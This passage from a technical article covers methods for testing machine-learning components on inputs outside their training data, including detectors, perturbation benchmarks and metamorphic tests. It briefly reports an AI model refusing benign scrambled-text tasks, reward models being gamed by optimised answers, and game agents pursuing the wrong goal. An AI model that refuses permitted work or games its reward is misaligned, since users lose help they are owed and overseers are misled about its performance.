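change in the column's water + rain + snow = 0.

If the network removes 5 kg of water from a column and produces 7 kg of rain, it has created 2 kg of water. A user could check for this mismatch while the model runs and treat it as a warning. But a network that removes 5 kg of water and produces 5 kg of rain passes this check even if there should have been no rain.

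Conformal prediction instead puts an interval around each output. The user collects n cases that the model did not train on and whose answers are known, then sorts the model's errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the half-width of the interval is the error at position 0.9(n + 1), so with 99 cases it is the 90th smallest error. A new answer then falls inside the interval at least 90% of the time, for any model and any error distribution. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning the new case is as likely as any of the 99 to have the largest error, the second largest, and so on.

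A shift in the inputs breaks this assumption. If the networks trained on x² have errors of at most 0.02 between −1 and 1, the method might produce an interval of 3.00 ± 0.02 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. Statisticians can reweight the known cases if they know how much more common each kind of input has become, but this doesn't work for kinds of input that the known cases don't include.

### Grading a detector with known answers

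Known-answer tests reveal a component's true error, so they can measure how good these warnings are. Suppose a tester runs a component on 1,000 inputs with reference answers and finds that it fails on 100. The detector, which doesn't receive the answers, flags 150 inputs, and 60 of those are failures.

| | Component fails | Component works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
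| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 60% of the failures, and 60% of its alarms are false. Its 150 alarms catch 60 failures, whereas flagging 150 inputs at random would catch about 15. The failure rate is 4.7% among the outputs it lets through, compared with 10% overall.

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common failures are. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs fail and the detector is just as sensitive, it catches 6 failures and raises 99 false alarms, so 94% of its alarms are false. A test suite made up mostly of difficult cases will therefore make a detector's alarms look more trustworthy than they are in ordinary use.

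For a detector that outputs a number, a tester can ask two further questions. One is whether larger warnings go with larger errors, and the other is whether the warnings have the right size. Haq tested both on known functions by computing the rank correlation between predicted variance and squared error and by fitting

squared error ≈ a + b × variance.

Ideally, a is 0 and b is 1. On the sine wave, Haq's own networks ranked the points almost perfectly, but their errors grew much faster than their variances. If a were 0 and b were 100, the ranking would be perfect, but every error bar would be ten times too short. Such a detector could still be used to choose which outputs to replace, but its variance would underestimate the likely size of the error.

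Dong and Cheng graded several warnings for a learned equation solver in the same way, using exact solutions. They trained the solver on sources made of waves with up to 12 cycles across a square, then added finer waves with up to 28. The amount of fine-wave content in the source correlated at 0.94 with the solver's error, compared with 0.31 for a warning based only on the familiar waves. Checking the input worked well here because training had never constrained the solver's response to the finer waves.

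Dong and Cheng also found a correlation of 1.000 between one warning and the error when the test sources contained only familiar waves in different proportions. This result means less than the previous one, even though it looks better, because they calculate the warning from the solver's response to each wave and the exact response, which they know for this equation. For these sources, their formula computes the error itself. Multiplying the average warning by the average strength of the ordinary test sources gives 0.1772 × 0.2286 = 0.0405, the average error they report. The correlation therefore confirms the algebra and the code, and the method needs a problem whose exact solution is already available.

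### Unfamiliarity and error

The main objection to novelty detectors is that detecting an unfamiliar input is not the same as detecting a wrong output. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors built on classifiers don't even measure unfamiliarity, only whether an input produces unusual internal features or an uncertain choice between the known classes.

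In one experiment, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher warning score than a random familiar one. The network did not need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so its features for cats and dogs almost entirely overlapped.

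To find out how much of this is unavoidable, the team trained an "oracle" on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images from larger collections. Even the oracle could not fully separate them. For the largest network, pretrained on internet data, its error was still over 5%. Ordinary detectors do worse than the oracle, largely because they lack information about which features matter. When the team used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful features, detection with the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one collection made detection worse on others.

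Detectors that rely on class uncertainty fail for a different reason. Many ordinary photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give, and the detector mistakes them for unfamiliar images. A network can also be very confident about a picture of something absent from its training data. When the team set thresholds to accept 95% of the familiar images, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones across 14 models.

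Li and colleagues also argue that more training data makes ensembles and similar methods worse at this task, because the plausible models come to agree everywhere. They demonstrated the effect by fitting a single linear layer on top of an already trained network. The argument is convincing for that layer but less so for ensembles of whole ReLU networks, which could still bend in different places outside the training range however much data they receive.

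The language example shows why the distinction between unfamiliarity and error matters. BART, a language model from 2020, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same 95% threshold, the detectors accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, so they were no better than chance. But SNLI poses the same task, so BART may well have answered many of those examples correctly. A detector that rejected them all would have scored perfectly in this experiment while discarding any correct answers. The detectors also accepted more than 92% of the examples from a third dataset, which is a more serious failure because its task was different.

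Training a model to be unsure about unusual inputs can make it less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained an image network this way, it detected new classes better on most benchmarks, but its accuracy on familiar classes in altered images, such as noisy ones, fell by over 10%. They conclude that developers must decide whether they want a model to cope with a change or to report it. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise cites studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at predicting failures. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), researchers usually evaluate these two abilities separately, although a system in use needs both.

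Learned simulators are further evidence that unfamiliarity alone can't predict the error. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) trained several networks to simulate a chemical reaction from random starting patterns, then tested them on lines and blobs. One network, me-UNet, stayed fairly accurate, while the transformers quickly diverged from the true solution. A detector that examined only the starting pattern would have given the same warning for all of them. But the transformers had also performed poorly on the familiar patterns, so extrapolation doesn't fully explain their failure.

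The size of the warning can also be misleading. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) tested models of flexible robot arms on designs up to 20% outside the training range. A plain DeepONet's error grew at first and then levelled off, and the DeepONet became the most accurate model at the largest distances from that range. A detector based on distance would have kept increasing its warning even after the error levelled off.

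### The case for a cautious fallback

People who use detectors to trigger a fallback can accept much of this, because they need a detector only to improve the combined system, not to be right about every input. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 inputs, the component's error is 1 when it works and 10 when it fails, while a conventional method's error is always 3.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
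| Component alone | 1.90 |
| Conventional method alone | 3.00 |
| Component, with the conventional method for flagged inputs | 1.66 |

The combination is best even though 60% of the alarms are false. It would not be worthwhile if the conventional method's error exceeded 4.6, the component's average error on the flagged inputs. Whether a fallback is worthwhile therefore depends as much on the accuracy of the conventional method as on the detector.

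Heuer and colleagues replaced the on-off switch with a gradual one. Their network, trained on simulations from one climate model and installed in another called ICON, also predicts its own error. The program converts this prediction into a percentile q, its rank among the predicted errors on held-out data. The network's share of the final answer is

λ = 1 − (q − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀), limited to between 0 and 1,

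and the conventional formulas supply the rest. With p₀ = 20 and p₁ = 60, a column at the 50th percentile gets a quarter of its answer from the network. These settings are cautious. Even on the held-out data, where the percentiles are evenly spread by definition, the network's average share is only 40%.

Several of the mixed versions did better than the conventional formulas alone, for instance on rainfall statistics. But the same network produces both the answer and the predicted error, so both may be wrong on the same unfamiliar inputs. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that Sanford's separate detector might be more reliable on such inputs, though their own method is easier to use.

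Stability is now a weaker argument for a fallback than it used to be. When Heuer and colleagues added random noise to the training inputs, the network ran stably for 20 simulated years even without the conventional formulas. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports stable runs on a coarse grid with several network designs, although the runs underestimated water vapour in the tropics. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran ICON for a simulated decade with a learned scheme for cloud particles. They credit physical constraints and repeated testing inside the full model for the stable run, and found that good scores outside the model were not enough. A stable run can still be inaccurate, and their scheme has not yet reduced the model's average errors.

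A warmer climate is a better reason for a fallback, because nobody can collect training data for every possible future. Heuer and colleagues expect their method to give more weight to the conventional formulas as conditions become less familiar, which they consider a strength. They also note that the network and the conventional formulas have different biases, so gradually moving from one to the other could itself change the simulated climate. A user could mistake that change for an effect of warming. Recording λ throughout the run, and repeating the run with the conventional formulas alone, would help separate the two effects.

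## What the cases share and how to build a test suite

The same three questions apply to known-answer tests of very different components: where the answer came from, what made the input unfamiliar, and whether the tester knew the training data. The table compares eleven cases on these points.

| Learned component | Source of the answer | What made the input unfamiliar | Training data known? | Main result | Main dispute or doubt |
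|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks for heat flow in a rod | Exact formula | Earlier and later times | Yes | Adapted networks beat plain ones | Test times were very close to the training window |
| Pangu-Weather | Theory and observation | Isolated disturbances in an average atmosphere | Yes | Realistic responses in four experiments | No tolerance fixed in advance |
| Climate emulators | Theory and physical models | Ocean 2 K or 4 K warmer | Yes | Three cooled the land | Cause unclear: land inputs, missing carbon dioxide or extrapolation |
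| FourCastNet | Records of past storms | No strong tropical cyclones in training | Yes | Storms stopped deepening near 988 hPa | Removing the storms may have taught the limit |
| Network inside a supersonic-flow solver | Solution on a finer mesh | Higher Mach number | Yes | Error nearly doubled | Speed or the low step could be the cause |
| DM21 density functional | Exact condition on fractional charges | Stretched molecules | Yes | Far more accurate than older functionals | Training data held near-equivalents |
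| Orbit transformer | Newton's law, planted in a simulation | Questions about force after training on positions | Yes | Accurate orbits, wrong forces | Design or fine-tuning could be the cause |
| Reasoning models | Puzzle rules, applied by a simulator | Larger puzzles | No | Accuracy fell to about zero | Output limits, impossible puzzles, small slips |
| Reward models | A larger reward model | Answers optimised for a high score | Yes | Their scores rose while the larger model's fell | Both models may share errors |
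| CoinRun agents | The game's stated goal | Coin in a new place | Yes | Ran past the coin | A later remedy worked only partly |
| Correction network in a climate model | Finer model, for long averages only | Drift of the simulation into new states | Yes | Switching it off in unfamiliar columns reduced some errors | Correcting less often might do the same |

The testers knew the training data in every case except that of the reasoning models, so nobody could confirm that the larger puzzles were new to those models. But testers who know the training data can still miss an overlap with the test data, as the dispute over DM21 showed.

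The disputes depended largely on how good the reference answer was. For DM21 and the orbit transformer, critics mostly accepted the known physics and criticized the training data or the fine-tuning. For the climate emulators and reward models, the reference was open to doubt. The orbit transformer also differs from the other cases because its solar systems were ordinary and only the task was new. Its failure is evidence of poor transfer to a new task, but provides little evidence about unusual orbits.

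### A procedure for one test

Suppose a learned solver for the heated rod, −u″ = f with both ends held at zero, was trained only on sources of the form f = S sin(kπx), with k equal to 1, 2 or 3 and a strength S between 50 and 200. The exact solution is u = S sin(kπx)/(k²π²). A tester could check whether the solver handles finer waves as follows.

1. State a claim that a result could refute. "The solver generalises" is too vague. "For k up to 9, its largest error stays below 5% of the correct peak" is specific enough.
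2. Derive the answer and check it by a second route. Differentiating u twice should give back the source, and a conventional solver on a fine grid should produce the same temperatures. In the heated-rod study by Yadav and colleagues, setting the time to zero would have exposed the error in the printed formula.
3. Confirm that the input is outside the training data in the stated respect. Here, that means searching the training sources for any wave with k above 3. Look for examples that determine the answer as well as for duplicates.
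4. Add a control case and a reference system that should pass. The control could be k = 2. The reference system is the conventional solver, reading the same input file. If it fails too, suspect the file.
5. Fix the tolerance, and check that a trivial guess would fail. With S = 100, the correct peak is 10.1 for k = 1 but only 0.41 for k = 5. An absolute tolerance of 0.5 looks strict for the broad wave, yet at k = 5 it would accept a solver that always outputs zero.
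6. Move along one axis, from inside the data to far outside. Keep S at 100 and try k = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The tempting alternative is to keep the peak of the solution at 1, but then the source's strength rises from 10 to 799 as k goes from 1 to 9, and a failure could come from either change.
7. Repeat over random seeds. Train several solvers from different starting weights, and test each on several cases per level.
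8. Report the whole curve and where it breaks.

Outsiders can't retrain a finished language model, but they can run it several times. *BeyondBench* (2025) ran its reasoning tests three times, and o3-mini scored 94.2% on easy problems, 80.7% on medium ones and 57.9% on hard ones. The 95% interval for the easy problems, 93.2% to 95.3%, covers variation between runs of one model, which is usually smaller than variation between separately trained models.

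Average accuracy can hide the point at which a model fails. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level of alteration at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on unaltered problems. If models A and B both solve 95% of the unaltered problems, the threshold for each is 76%.

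| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 93% | 90% | 71% | 40% | 77.6% |
| Model B | 78% | 78% | 78% | 77% | 77% | 77.6% |

Model A is safe to use with small changes but collapses at level 4. Model B never collapses by this definition, although it loses 17 points as soon as anything changes. The collapse point alone would make B look better than it is, so the curve needs to be reported alongside it.

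### Perturbation suites

A perturbation suite applies many planned changes to the same starting problems. Some of these changes should not affect the answer. In an example from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size detail doesn't change the total of 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

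Other changes should alter the answer by a known amount, which helps catch a model that has memorised the original answer. In another of the team's examples, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. If the price drops further to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the answer becomes $24. Adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 reduces it to $18.

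*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes a test that changes the numbers in problems a model has already solved and recomputes the answers. But a model that solves each problem 80% of the time will solve only about 80% of these problems on a second attempt, even if the numbers stay the same. The tester therefore also has to rerun the unaltered problems.

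A change can also make a problem unanswerable, so that the right response is to say so. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) does this by deleting premises from competition problems. Golsefid tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on school problems made unanswerable in five ways. The models reliably objected when information was missing or the evidence was invented, but all four did badly when the premise was impossible, usually calculating an answer anyway.

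The planned steps need a measured size, especially when a language model writes the altered problems. Golsefid measures how much of the text changed:

change = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. If two 40-character texts have 30 matching characters, the change is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. For most kinds of alteration, this measurement decides the level, whatever level the tester asked for. It makes the levels reproducible, but it is a poor measure of difficulty. Inserting "not" barely changes the score and can reverse the answer.

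### Combinations of changes

Suppose the tester of the rod solver varies four things: the fineness of the waves, their strength, the length of the rod and the temperature at one end. Each has five levels, including its baseline value. Changing one at a time takes 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 cases. Testing every combination takes 5⁴ = 625 cases, or 3,125 runs if each is run with five random seeds.

The 17 cases can't reveal a failure that occurs only when two axes change together. There are six pairs of axes, each with 4 × 4 combinations of changed levels, so testing all the pairs adds 96 cases, for a total of 113.

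A cheaper method is to number the levels 0 to 4, with 0 as the baseline, and choose two numbers a and b. The four axes then get the levels

a, b, a + b, a + 2b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The 25 choices of a and b include every pair of levels on every pair of axes exactly once. However, every case except the baseline changes at least three axes, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. A sensible plan is to run the 17 single changes, then the 25 combinations, and return the axes to baseline one at a time whenever a combination fails.

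The tester also has to remove impossible combinations, such as near-freezing air with a tropical amount of water vapour.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks whether the answers to two versions of a problem have the relation that theory requires. It can be used when nobody knows the right answer to either version. The equation for the heated rod is linear, so with both ends at zero, doubling the source must double the temperature everywhere, even if the source is a measured pattern with no formula. If a learned solver gives a peak of 3.0 for one source and 5.2 for twice that source, at least one answer is wrong.

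A component can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. A solver that outputs 80% of the correct temperature passes the doubling test, and so does one that always outputs zero. Both would fail a test against a single known answer, such as sin(πx) for the source π² sin(πx), so the two kinds of test work best together.

Metamorphic testing came from software engineering, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for language software in a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as understanding negation or names, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in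 the opposite one.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another changed the output of Google's program in 20.8% of cases. Adding insults such as "You are lame" to tweets directed at airlines made the same program's rating noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time. Each of the three programs failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

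They also tested two networks, BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Both were about 91% accurate on held-out data. Swapping the order of the two questions changed BERT's verdict in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2%, although the correct answer doesn't depend on the order.

One result looks unfair. In the sentiment test, BERT and RoBERTa failed 94.6% and 81.8% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." The testers counted a probability between one third and two thirds as neutral, but the training data had only positive and negative labels, so the networks had no examples from which to learn that convention.

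These programs are long out of date, but the method revealed faults that held-out scores had not. In one user study, people using CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. Golsefid's answer-preserving changes are graded versions of CheckList's invariance tests.

### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems so popular that its test questions may have leaked into training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues, at Apple, turned 100 of these questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They checked that every template reproduced the original answer and read ten random samples of each template's versions. They also reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

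They tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | New values and two extra conditions | New values and an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
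| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The team wrote that all the models did worse on the new versions, but in their own figures o1-mini improved slightly. They also suggested that language models can't reason logically. Their full results give identical scores for several pairs of models, such as the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 7B, although those two differ greatly on the original questions. The matching scores are probably a copying error.

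The small drops in the third column are hard to interpret because there were only 100 original questions. A model that would get 90% right in the long run could easily score 87% or 93% on 100 questions by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the new scores with the original score as if that score were exact. They later acknowledged that their results would not be statistically significant under a test that treats both scores as uncertain.

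*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the comparison for 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. It allowed each template to have its own difficulty and found a significant change in only eight models. It also found that the new questions contained systematically larger numbers, which explained the change in four of those eight. This broke the rule to change one axis at a time, because the test was meant to measure familiarity with particular questions but also made the arithmetic harder.

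The reanalysis used only 100 original questions, too few to detect a small drop, so the other 12 models may also have been affected. Larger numbers can't explain the whole drop. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), letting a model run code, which removes arithmetic errors, did not make it more robust to new names and numbers.

Długosz and colleagues did not examine the questions with irrelevant clauses, where the drops are much too large to be chance. But some of those clauses are misleading. One question asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The right answer is $291, but o1-preview answered $261.90. Readers usually expect a stated fact to matter, so some people would probably make the same mistake. Giving the questions to people would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

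### MATH-Perturb and newer models

Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the method of solution intact. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a small change makes the original method fail. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and wrote two versions of each with new answers. The simple version needs the same method as the original, and the hard version needs a different one. A second annotator checked every problem, and the team reviewed those where o1-mini's answer differed from the key.

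For example, in one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The chance that the three are sitting together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must be sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second person can be any of the ten, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the hard version in half of 20 attempts, sometimes by solving the original problem instead.

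| Model | Original (%) | Simple version (%) | Hard version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The hard versions are meant to be harder, so the drop in the last column doesn't by itself show memorisation. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. Of the errors they read, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods, though 20 answers give only a rough estimate.

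MetaMath gives clearer evidence. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set and 5.2% of those from its test set. On the simple versions, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared once the problems changed.

All these scores are for older models. Newer ones solve nearly all of the original problems. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) reports a score of 96.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested more recent models on 60 or so harder competition problems from the AIME. They altered the problems in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the model how to undo the change. Average accuracy across the 13 alterations fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two smaller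 open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%.

Golikov and colleagues say that these changes don't affect the difficulty of the problems, which is true of the mathematics, but the model also has to decode the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on one set of problems written in alternating rows and 65% when the same text ran up and down columns. A control in which the model only decodes the text would show how much of the drop comes from reading.

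### False failures and false passes

A component can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, or pass without having that ability. The table lists common causes and a check for each.

| Result | Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False failure | Impossible item | River crossing with six pairs and a boat for three | Solve every item with a separate program |
| False failure | Output limit | Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks | Calculate the length of a correct answer |
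| False failure | Unphysical input | GraphCast with real temperatures and unrelated winds | Run a physical model on the same input |
| False failure | Badly encoded input | Reversed text that contains a command to delete a character | Convert the input back and compare |
| False pass | Leakage | DM21's half-electron atoms | Find training examples that determine the answer |
| False pass | Interpolation | Crystals with five or more elements | Measure how close the training data lie |
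| False pass | Loose qualitative match | Pangu-Weather's storms | Fix a numerical tolerance first |
| False pass | Tuning on the tests | Adjusting the heated-rod settings until predictions were accurate | Keep an unused set for the final test |

Impossible items also turn up in well-known benchmarks. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) started with 500 MATH problems and dropped 28 after an audit for unsolvable problems. Golikov and colleagues found the encoding fault before it did damage. Reversing a formula's characters can put a backslash before the letter b, and some software reads that pair as a backspace, so they inserted spaces.

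Refusals are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% in the same tests, mainly because it declined to process scrambled text. The team suspects that the model's safety filters misclassified the text as an attack. Such a refusal is a false failure if the claim is about mathematical reasoning, but a real one if the claim is that the model will help a user with scrambled text. Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers lets readers use whichever figure they need.

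The tester's choice of correct answer can also be debatable. The performance of all four of Golsefid's models collapsed when the problem was followed by an instruction that contradicted it. The test counts only the original answer as correct, even when the added text is an explicit instruction to disregard the problem. Someone who wants a model to obey the latest instruction would mark some of those failures as passes.

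Developers can tune on the tests without intending to. A developer who tries ten designs and keeps the one that scores best on cases outside the training data has used those cases to choose the design. The score then overstates how well the design works, just as a held-out score does when it is used both to choose a design and to report its performance. Each new round of development needs fresh test cases.

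### What a pass or a failure justifies

A pass supports a claim about nearby inputs if the curve is smooth and the tester has covered both sides, but it doesn't support a claim about changes in a parameter that nobody varied. For example, a solver that handles nine waves at strength 100 may still fail at strength 1,000.

Passing many cases can support a claim about reliability only if the cases are sampled at random, rather than chosen by hand, from the situations in which people will use the component. Even then, passing all 60 cases is compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%, because a component that fails 5% of the time would pass all 60 nearly one time in 20. A pass also doesn't show how the component reached the answer, since memorised examples, built-in structure and a learned rule can all produce the same output.

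If the control case and the reference system passed, a single failure refutes a claim that the component always works, but not a claim of 95% reliability. The failure alone doesn't show its cause. To attribute it to the training data, the tester has to change the data and retrain, as in the hurricane experiment. Attributing it to the architecture requires showing that other reasonable designs of that kind fail too, which was not true of the orbit transformer.
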